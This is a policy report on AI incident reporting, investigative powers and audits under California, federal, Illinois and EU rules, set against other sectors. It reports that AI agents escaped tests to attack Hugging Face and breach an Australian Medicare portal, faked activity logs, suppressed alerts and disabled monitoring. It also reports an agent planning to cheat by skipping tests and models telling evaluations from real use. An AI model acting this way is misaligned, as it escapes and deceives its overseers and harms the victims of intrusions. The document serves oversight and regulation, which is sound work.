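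The word "could" in OpenAI's wording is broad and might cover some failed attacks, but the rest is narrow because both conditions have to hold. It might exclude an agent that wrecked a company's systems without reading anything confidential, or one that escaped and did nothing further. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to an incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website, and such a hijacking need not expose confidential information. OpenAI's wording closely fits the Hugging Face attack, which may be a reason to distrust it as a general rule.

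Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 when the 2027–2028 legislative session opened in December, and the legislature can start advancing it in January. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), the bill would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one and require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents. The lower threshold has attracted more attention, but only the disclosure requirement would have made the Hugging Face attack reportable, since nobody was hurt.

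In Congress, the FRONTIER Act as introduced omits the words about death and injury that kept the Californian rule from applying. The bill would have required a developer in OpenAI's position to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had lost control of a frontier model. The revisions that Representative Trahan published on 19 November contain a near-miss clause and a "should have known" clause. Kelley reported that another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wants the bill to prescribe how developers contain their models. That would give developers a duty to prevent escapes as well as report them.

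A near-miss clause closes the gap left by undefined terms such as "loss of control". If a second barrier stops an agent that has already broken through the first, the developer can argue that it never lost control, but it can hardly deny that it came close. A "should have known" clause covers companies that fail to notice an incident. Under the original bill, Alder's reporting period starts on day 9, when the hospital contacts it. With the clause, if Alder should have recognised the attack from the alert on day 4, its report would be due on day 7, two days before the hospital's message. The clause would penalise poor monitoring and remove the incentive to avoid looking for incidents, which exists when reporting duties depend on actual knowledge.

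A separate U.S. House bill from June 2026, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, was written before the attack became public and leaves the main definitions to officials. The Secretary of Commerce would consult developers and outside experts, then set the thresholds that decide which models and developers the law covers. Officials can revise a regulation faster than Congress can revise a statute, but they can also weaken it with less public attention.

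In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) treats the problem as one of implementation as well as drafting, and writes that California still has to ensure, among other things, that companies report enough information about serious incidents.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. The government did not hear about it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that Australia was planning tougher regulation in response.

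At least nine weeks passed between the breach in June and the news of it in September, more than four times the longest deadline in any of the AI rules compared above. But those deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that took eight weeks to notice a breach could still report on time.

None of the American rules would clearly have helped Australia. SB 53 would not have covered a breach that injured nobody. The FRONTIER Act might have produced a report to the Under Secretary, who would have had to keep it confidential. California's list of bodies that may receive incident reports includes neither foreign governments nor victims. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that held the data to report a breach, but it cannot report an intrusion it has not detected. A developer whose agent breaks into someone else's system may be able to identify the victim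 from its own logs. A rule for AI agents should therefore require the developer to tell the victim directly, and quickly enough for the victim to change its passwords.

### How reporting has worked in other sectors

Aviation has the best-known system for reporting near misses, and it began after one airline's warning failed to reach another. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a hill while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

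The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started an incident reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their errors to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to a public database. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports and now receives roughly 100,000 a year.

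Its immunity is narrower than people often suppose. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot:

- broke the rule inadvertently;
- sent the report within ten days;
- has had no finding of a violation in the previous five years.

Accidents, crimes and a lack of competence fall outside the protection. The system therefore buys information about honest mistakes without excusing serious misconduct.

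The immunity for pilots transfers imperfectly to AI because it protects individuals whose careers depend on their licences, while the AI laws impose duties on companies. The nearest equivalent of a pilot is probably an engineer who notices that an AI agent has left its test environment. Such engineers have no licence to lose, and they need protection from their employer more than from the state.

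Most side effects of medicines go unreported when the people who notice them gain nothing by reporting them. American drug companies must report serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning of them, but they mostly learn of side effects from doctors and patients, who in many countries report voluntarily. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review covered 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the reports received with independent estimates of how many side effects had occurred. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and it was still 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs.

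Medicines regulators treat reports as signals of a possible problem, not as a measure of how often it occurs. The same approach would suit AI, because users who receive dangerous advice may not recognise it as an incident. Large automated attacks should be easier to detect, though OpenAI's record in 2026 casts doubt on this.

Crash reporting for automated vehicles is the closest example of compulsory incident reporting for a new technology. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, issued a standing order requiring companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and certain driver-assistance systems. Companies had one day to report the more serious crashes. An amendment in June 2025 extended that deadline to five days and ended the requirement to report some less serious crashes. NHTSA publishes the data with the companies'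 names, but a company can ask it to withhold the description of a crash as confidential business information.

In roughly the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and Tesla accounted for 273 of them. NHTSA cautioned against using the figures to rank manufacturers. Tesla had many cars on the road and received crash data from them automatically, while some rivals had to wait for customers to complain. Published counts can make the company with the best monitoring look the most dangerous, and AI developers would face the same problem. A regulator can reduce this problem by also publishing how much each company's models are used and how closely the company monitors them.

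A report filed under the order can also mislead by omission. The robotaxi company Cruise, for example, at first left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

Europe's data-breach rules set a low threshold for reporting, and regulators receive many trivial reports. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organisations to notify a regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. They may send the details in stages. If the risk is high, they must also tell the people affected. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 notifications a day across Europe in the year to January 2025, and 443 a day in the following year. In Ireland, about half of the notifications in 2024 concerned letters or emails sent to the wrong person.

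In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting GDPR breach notices to high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours, which suggests that it considers the original rule too broad. But the volume of GDPR notices is a poor argument against near-miss reporting for frontier AI, because the GDPR covers almost every organisation in Europe, while only a few companies train frontier models. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has admitted about 80 losses of control, which is roughly the number of data-breach notices filed in Europe every four hours.

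A regulator can also receive the right information and fail to use it. In some General Motors cars of the 2000s, the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM employees had known of problems with the switch for about a decade before the company began recalling 2.6 million cars in 2014.

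NHTSA also had warnings. Its staff considered investigating airbag failures in these cars in 2007 and 2010, but decided against it both times. Its files included a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash in 2006, which linked the ignition switch's position to the airbags' failure. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that one employee first screened about 330 consumer complaints a day in roughly half a working day, which leaves less than a minute for each.

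SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports, but not to investigate them, reply or explain a decision to do nothing. If the office overlooked a pattern as NHTSA did, the confidentiality rules would keep outsiders from noticing it. A better rule would give the regulator a deadline too, and require it to explain in writing why it closed a serious report.

### Whether reports should be confidential or public

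Supporters of confidential reporting argue that people will not describe their mistakes frankly if what they say may appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Aviation is good evidence for this, particularly because pilots distrusted the FAA's own programme and then used NASA's. For AI, security is another argument for confidentiality, because a detailed account of how an agent escaped may reveal a software flaw that others could exploit before anyone repairs it.

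Supporters of publication reply that if reports are secret, outsiders cannot spot a problem that both the company and the regulator have failed to address. The ignition-switch case is good evidence for this, because journalists, victims' lawyers and independent engineers might have connected the crashes earlier if they had seen everything NHTSA held. Publication also lets customers compare companies and gives other developers useful warnings.

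Much of the disagreement over publishing incident reports depends on whether anyone else can detect the incident. A car crash leaves wreckage, witnesses and often a police report, so a manufacturer that conceals one risks being found out. Publishing crash reports therefore does little to discourage manufacturers from being candid. If an AI agent escapes inside a company's own network and harms nobody, only a few employees may know. The regulator then depends on the company's cooperation, so a promise of confidentiality matters more.

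Several sectors therefore run both kinds of reporting. US airlines must notify the federal accident investigation board of accidents immediately, and the board publishes its findings, while near misses go to NASA without names. In nuclear power, operators report specified events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which posts most of the notices online. Operators also share more detailed lessons confidentially through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

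An AI law could make a similar distinction between harmful incidents and near misses. If a model injures someone or breaks into another organisation's systems, the regulator would publish the developer's name and a short account within weeks, withholding technical details until the affected parties have repaired the flaw. Near misses would go to a separate office that could not impose penalties and would publish the lessons without names. A developer that reported a near miss promptly would not be penalised for it, but could be penalised for concealing evidence or repeating a failure it had promised to correct. There are so few frontier developers, however, that a description of the model could be enough to identify its maker even with the name removed.

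California currently gives a serious attack and a minor internal failure the same confidential treatment, if they qualify for a report. The first yearly summary from the Office of Emergency Services, due from 1 January 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated. It will not include the Hugging Face attack unless somebody reported the attack voluntarily and the office reviewed it as a critical safety incident.

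## Investigating a company that may not cooperate

An incident report contains only what a company knows and chooses to write down. To check it, a regulator needs evidence the company controls: records of what the model did, test results, messages between employees and sometimes the model itself. A company that fears fines or lawsuits has good reason to hand over as little as possible, so what the regulator learns depends heavily on its legal powers.

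### Six ways to obtain evidence

The table runs from the weakest power to the most intrusive.

| Power | If the company refuses | Evidence about an AI system | What the company must have kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary questions | Nothing happens | Summaries and documents that the company selects | Whatever it chooses |
| Formal information request | Possible fine | Test results, incident counts, written explanations | Test records, incident files, old versions of policies |
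| Subpoena and sworn testimony | Court order, then punishment for contempt | Internal messages, drafts, full logs, employees' accounts | Emails, chat messages and logs from before the incident |
| Technical access | Possible fine | The model's behaviour in the regulator's own tests; source code or weights | The exact version of the model, with its instructions, tools and safeguards |
| Unannounced inspection | Fine, or entry under a warrant | Unedited files, monitoring screens, actual working practice | Files and logs still on its systems that day |
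| Inspectors stationed on site | Possible loss of its licence | Ignored alerts and near misses as they happen | Little, because inspectors see events themselves |

Investigators often need several of these powers. They can test a model to find out whether it is able to break into a server and how it would behave with better safeguards, but they may need company emails to find out whether a manager ignored a warning about it.

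A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or give testimony. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) made 16 requests to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face. It asked for every document on the tests that led to the attack, records of other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, and any notes that agents had left for later versions of themselves. If OpenAI no longer had a document, the company had to say who destroyed it, when and why. Gizmodo (2026) reported a deadline of 14 September.

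The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the state also demanded the name of everyone at the company who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. Those people would be valuable witnesses, but to answer, the company has to list its internal critics, and managers may read the list. Staff face less risk if they can contact investigators directly.

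An unannounced inspection gives a company little time to delete files. EU competition officials can enter a company's offices, copy records and seal rooms overnight. In 2008, the European Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million over a broken seal. But at an AI developer, most of the evidence is on remote servers. To find it, inspectors would need working accounts and someone who understands the systems.

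### What the company must keep before anyone asks

An investigator cannot compel a company to hand over evidence that no longer exists. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Logs of an agent's commands show what it did, but to find out why, investigators may also need its training data, its standing instructions and the web pages it read, since any of these could have contributed to the incident.

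Even complete records may not be enough to determine the cause of an incident. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had all its own records but could only hypothesize that several changes to training had combined badly.

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called a chain of thought, can be excellent evidence. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained its plan to cheat by skipping tests. But if developers penalise a model for such reasoning, it may learn to hide its plans and keep cheating. Investigators should therefore compare the chain of thought with commands, network traffic and the victim's records.

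Logs also have to be kept where the agents can't tamper with them. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

Aviation investigators have lost evidence because a recorder's memory was too short. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit voice recorder held only two hours of sound, and nobody stopped it in time, so it recorded over the accident. Congress responded by requiring recorders that hold 25 hours.

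After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states led by the Iowa Attorney General tried to prevent a similar loss by asking OpenAI on 4 August to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data (State attorneys general, 2026). The letter was only a request, but American courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it should expect a lawsuit, and a company that has received such a letter would struggle to claim it didn't expect one. Alabama's subpoena then legally required OpenAI to preserve the material.

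Investigators who request logs after an attack may find that the company has already deleted them. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but it sets no comparable period for general-purpose models. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice agree to keep the information they gather about a serious incident for five years, but this commitment only takes effect once they have noticed the incident.

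A law could require developers to keep the logs of powerful agents for a fixed period, whether or not anything seems to have gone wrong. Thirty days would be too short, because the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach at least nine weeks after it happened. Six months would be a reasonable minimum for agents in internal tests, where logs contain little customer data. A minimum is harder to set for customers' conversations, because storing them for longer exposes more private information if someone steals them.

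### Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act

Article 91 gives the Commission, acting through its AI Office, the power to demand information from providers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the Office test the models. The procedure normally runs as follows:

1. The AI Office may begin with a structured dialogue, but it does not have to.
2. The Commission sends a request under Article 91. It must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
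3. The provider replies. Its lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.
4. If the information is insufficient to judge whether the provider is complying, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It may also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts.
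5. The Commission requests access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing.

Article 92 does not mention model weights, though "other technical means" could plausibly include them. It also does not let the AI Office enter a model developer's premises, whereas the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, lets the Commission enter a platform's premises. The AI Office has wider powers, taken from product-safety law, over AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, but these probably do not extend to an unreleased model in a laboratory.

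Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, ignores a request, or denies access for an evaluation, even if its model is safe. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, the same as for breaking the Act's main duties. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for failing to answer or denying access. Those figures match Article 99, which covers misleading answers to national authorities.

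In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million under merger law for misleadingly answering that it could not reliably match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts.

### What separates a simple request from a binding decision

The AI Office called its first requests "simple requests for information", a term from EU competition law. Under competition law, a company can't be fined for ignoring a simple request, but it can be fined for giving a misleading answer. If the Commission instead demands the information by decision, the company must answer. The Commission can then fine it for not answering and add a penalty for each day of delay, and the company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

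The AI Act is less clear. Article 91 mentions only requests, and Article 101 appears to permit a fine for ignoring any of them. As adopted in 2024, Article 101 does not provide for daily penalties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a procedure closer to competition law. Under that procedure, companies must by law supply what the Commission formally requests, but a company that doesn't answer risks a fine only after the Commission sends another request.

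In practice, the difference mainly affects companies that don't answer. A company can be punished for a false answer from the start, but one that says nothing gets another chance to respond. This gives a company with something to hide a reason to delay, which matters when logs are being lost.

### The AI Office's first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent these requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their heavier duties. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

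Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models from theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

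By 9 October the Commission had also demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by their systems (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

A Commission spokesperson later described questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It is unclear whether these were the October questions or a further round.

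On the evidence so far, the Office has moved fairly quickly from voluntary documents to formal requests, but it has not announced an evaluation under Article 92. Stanciuc reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, several civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, the Office would have trouble recognising a misleading answer, so the threat of a fine for giving one is weak.

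### California's investigation of OpenAI

California began formally investigating the Hugging Face attack in September. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena served on 30 September. The state sued 47 days later, on 16 November.

The California Attorney General alleges in a court complaint that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with a small amount of public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. It also says OpenAI refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". If this is accurate, California received hardly any of the evidence that would explain the attack, such as agents' logs and engineers' messages to one another in the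 weeks before it.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to investigators, compared with the 27 it had disclosed publicly. The difference could have an innocent explanation, such as OpenAI finding more incidents after it published its count or using a narrower definition in public. OpenAI's response to investigators, which the state considers obstructive, still roughly tripled the number of incidents that outsiders knew about.

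OpenAI disputes the state's account of its conduct. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out one company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. In the reply Boone quotes, Pusateri says OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. The quoted passages do not address the allegation about redacted messages. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI's answers met its legal duties.

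California could have asked a court to enforce the subpoenas. By suing, it also gained the ordinary tools of civil litigation, such as questioning employees under oath and asking a judge to penalise a party that withholds evidence. The suit asks the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices. But litigation is slow, and OpenAI's models will probably change several times before a trial.

### When a product behaves differently under test

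Technical access is much less useful to a regulator if the model behaves well only during tests. Volkswagen deceived American regulators for years by installing a "defeat device" in its diesel cars. This software detected an official emissions test from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't turn, and limited the car's pollution during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

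The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, commissioned West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars in ordinary driving. In 2014 the team reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests.

Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair. California's air regulator tested the repaired cars and found their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. The researchers who found the discrepancy had no power to force an explanation. As the company prepared its admission, about 40 employees destroyed thousands of documents, and in 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to fraud and obstructing justice.

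An AI developer could do something similar by giving the regulator a model with stricter safeguards than the one its staff or customers use. A model might also behave differently during testing without anyone at the company intending it. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could often distinguish evaluations from real use, though less accurately than people could.

A regulator can guard against a substituted model by recording a digital fingerprint of the weights and checking it against the version in use. It can also open ordinary customer accounts under other names and repeat its tests there. Neither measure stops a model from detecting a test, so the regulator should also compare test results with logs of real work. Outside researchers can help test released models, much as the West Virginia team tested ordinary cars on ordinary roads. They cannot test a model that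 a company uses only internally, so the regulator has to rely on compulsory powers in those cases.

### Accident boards and resident inspectors

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to find their causes. It has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. It can issue subpoenas and recommend changes, but it cannot fine anyone or make rules. Federal law bars the use of the Board's reports, including its findings on probable cause, as evidence in suits for damages. Courts may still admit its investigators' factual reports, so victims can use the facts the investigators gathered.

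The NTSB lets manufacturers, airlines and unions contribute technical experts to an investigation, but excludes their lawyers. This would suit AI, where companies have much of the expertise. The NTSB can also remove a participant, as it did with Tesla in 2018 after the company published information about a crash still under investigation.

NTSB investigators have already explained a fatal error by an automated system. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The investigators used the car's data to establish that its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to predict her path because it kept changing its classification of her. They also found weaknesses in Uber's safety management. An AI agent's logs might support a similar reconstruction, although a large language model's decision is harder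 to explain than a list of classifications.

Even the NTSB can struggle to get information. Two months after the Alaska Airlines accident, the agency's chair told senators that Boeing had not supplied the names of the 25 people who worked on the doors at its factory. Boeing provided the names that day. It could not provide a record of who had removed the panel during assembly, because it had never created one.

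The Chemical Safety Board applies the same approach to industrial chemical accidents. It cannot impose fines, and federal law keeps its conclusions out of damages suits. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, its owner, Transocean, still refused to comply fully with the Board's subpoenas, arguing that the Board had no authority over the accident. An appeals court rejected that argument in September 2014, more than four years after the explosion. Promising not to punish a company will not secure its cooperation if it faces billions of dollars in claims from others.

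The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear plants, normally at least two at each site. Operators must give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, and must not announce an inspector's arrival to other staff unless the inspector asks. The inspectors see maintenance and shift changes as well as accidents, and report violations to the commission, which can penalise the operator.

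Inspectors can miss a fault even when they are on site. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Congress's audit office later found that the regulator's inspectors had known of acid deposits on the lid but had not recognised their significance.

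Resident inspectors are more practical for frontier AI than for most software, because so few companies train the most capable models. An inspector at OpenAI might have questioned the signs that California says the company ignored or missed before the attack. Accident boards are better suited to explaining a serious incident in depth and spreading the lessons to other developers. A country could reasonably have both, since they do different jobs, but both need people who can read agents' logs. An inspector who cannot read them would be in much the same position as the inspectors at Davis-Besse.

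### Legal limits on investigators

**Warrants.** In the United States, inspectors usually need a warrant to enter business premises without consent. The Supreme Court established this for workplace-safety inspectors in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), but it also held that a neutral inspection plan can justify a warrant without the evidence of wrongdoing that a criminal search requires. In 2015 the Court listed only four industries that it had treated as closely regulated enough to inspect without a warrant: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. AI development is unlikely to join them soon, so a law that relies on surprise inspections should include a fast way to get a warrant. Congress could also require companies to accept inspections as a condition of a licence.

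**Privilege.** A company's communications seeking legal advice are generally confidential, but the underlying facts are not, so a company cannot protect an agent's log by sending it to a lawyer. Reports that lawyers commission after an incident cause more disputes. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. In EU competition investigations, privilege does not cover advice from a company's own salaried lawyers, and the courts may well apply the same rule to the AI Act. Alabama's subpoena requires OpenAI to list each document it withholds, with its author, recipients and subject, so that the state can contest the claim of privilege.

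**Trade secrets.** Companies can rarely refuse a lawful demand just because the information is commercially valuable. They can insist that the authority keep it confidential, and the AI Act requires this for source code and other trade secrets. A model's weights need more protection than most documents, since a thief who copied them could run the model. A regulator should normally examine them on the developer's secured computers to avoid creating another copy.

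**Self-incrimination.** American companies have no constitutional right to withhold documents because they are incriminating, but individual employees can refuse to give testimony that would incriminate them. EU law gives companies slightly more protection. In competition cases, the Commission can demand documents and facts but cannot make a company admit that it broke the law. An AI Office question such as "How many times did agents leave the test environment?" is therefore less open to legal challenge than "Why did you fail to assess this risk?"

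### Whether to separate learning from punishment

The main argument for separation is that people are franker with a body that cannot punish them, which is also the reasoning behind NASA's reporting scheme for pilots. An engineer who approved a badly isolated test knows things that no log contains, such as why the test seemed safe at the time. If an interview could lead to a fine for the company or prosecution of the engineer, lawyers will advise saying little. Investigators who have to prove a violation may also stop once they have proved it, and so miss causes that break no law, such as a common software tool or an industry-wide habit.

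However, a body that only makes recommendations relies on others to act. Two separate investigations also cost more, can compete for the same few experts, and may disturb each other's evidence. Companies sometimes use talk of learning to avoid responsibility. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and withholding information, and if that is true, a confidential discussion of lessons would be inadequate.

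The evidence favours partly separating investigation from enforcement. Pilots and engineers do give aviation investigators useful, candid accounts, but Transocean's conduct is strong evidence that companies may resist even an investigator that cannot fine them. A board that investigates AI incidents should therefore be independent of the agency that enforces the law, but have powers to compel cooperation from the start, including the power to order a developer to preserve logs within hours. No AI law in force in the EU or the American states creates such a board, and both the AI Office and California's Attorney General investigate in order to enforce.

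The enforcement agency should be able to obtain the same logs, test results and emails as the board, because these records existed before the investigation. Otherwise a company could make damaging evidence unusable in penalty proceedings by giving it to the board first. Interviews and the board's conclusions should stay out of those proceedings, because people would speak less freely without that protection.

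The protection should not cover lies to the board or the destruction of evidence. American transport law already has an exception for serious wrongdoing. The NTSB hands the lead to the FBI if the Attorney General, in consultation with the NTSB's chair, finds that an accident may have been an intentional crime. Concealment needs a more limited rule. If an engineer tells the board that a manager ordered staff to delete logs, the board should be able to tell the enforcement agency that logs are missing and when they disappeared, without identifying the engineer.

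## Relying on auditors and on companies' own certification

Investigations usually begin after something has gone wrong. Routine checking takes more work because someone has to read test results, try out safeguards and confirm that staff follow procedures at every company, every year. Most regulators leave much of this work to private auditors or the companies' own employees.

Governments delegate partly because most of the people who understand the product work in the industry. Delegation also moves the cost from taxpayers to companies, and companies spend less time waiting for a government inspector. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, defends delegation for AI because it says private specialists have more expertise and capacity than government, and competition gives them an incentive to do the work well.

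Competition among auditors can also weaken audits. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor that reports a serious failing may lose the contract to a more lenient rival. Employees who check their own company's work have even more to lose, since their employer decides their pay and promotion.

### What California and Illinois require

California's SB 53 requires no audit. A large developer only has to describe in its safety framework how it uses outside assessors (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Ziosi calls the law's approach "trust but verify", because companies design and disclose their own practices and public bodies then check their claims. For now, the checking is weaker than the disclosure. Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Elon Musk's xAI complies by publishing a "barebones" framework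 in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more.

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

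The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework would prevent a catastrophe, so a developer that commits to little in its framework will get a clean report if it meets those commitments.

The developer must show the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the job, but it may forbid note-taking and copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. Those limits make sense for model weights, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the state receives only a copy of the report that the developer has redacted.

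Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. The law requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no settled standards exist for frontier AI, and the law gives Illinois no explicit power to write any. Bullock still considers the audit provisions well designed and attributes these problems to the limited capacity of a state government. There may also be few suitable auditors. Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence from the developers.

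### The FRONTIER Act's auditors and verification organisations

The federal bill has two kinds of check. The first, which closely follows Illinois, would require every large developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with its own framework. The federal version would give the auditor access to staff and computer systems as well as documents.

In the second check, which applies only to very large developers, an independent verification organisation would assess whether a company's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

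Under the introduced text on LegiScan, an organisation needs a licence from the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It must submit a plan setting out its tests, methods, staff qualifications and procedure for prescribing repairs. The Under Secretary must find the plan adequate and the organisation independent of the AI industry. The organisation can lose its licence if it departs from the plan, if its methods become obsolete or if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected. In the last case, it can keep the licence if it shows that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make.

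The developer must give the organisation unredacted records and access to staff and systems on request. Any confidentiality rules the developer imposes must be narrowly tailored, and the organisation must describe in its report any material limit on what it could see.

Suppose a verification organisation finds weaknesses at Alder, the fictional maker of a widely sold chatbot, and completes its report on 1 March:

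- On 1 March it sends the report to Alder and the Under Secretary simultaneously, which prevents Alder from negotiating over a draft that officials never see in its final form.
- By 15 March Alder tells the organisation in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations.
- By 22 March the organisation gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
- By 31 March Alder sends that opinion to the Under Secretary with a summary of the findings, and publishes a redacted copy of the assessment.

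These reports would come at least every six months. If the organisation learned between reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident or to see whether a second team reaches the same findings.

If the organisation determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then consider an emergency order. The Comptroller General's yearly review of the organisations' independence would also cover how many hold licences, whether they can meet demand and what prevents new ones from entering the market.

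### Disputes over the federal scheme

Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Nobody has reliable figures for this cost-benefit test. The test can also permit very large risks. A model that its developer expects to bring $200 billion in benefits could pass despite a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, because the expected loss is $100 billion. The people harmed by the catastrophe may also receive little of the benefit.

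Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that developers would make this calculation themselves when deciding whether to release a model. The verification organisation would review the developer's judgment, but the bill does not require the developer to wait for the organisation's approval.

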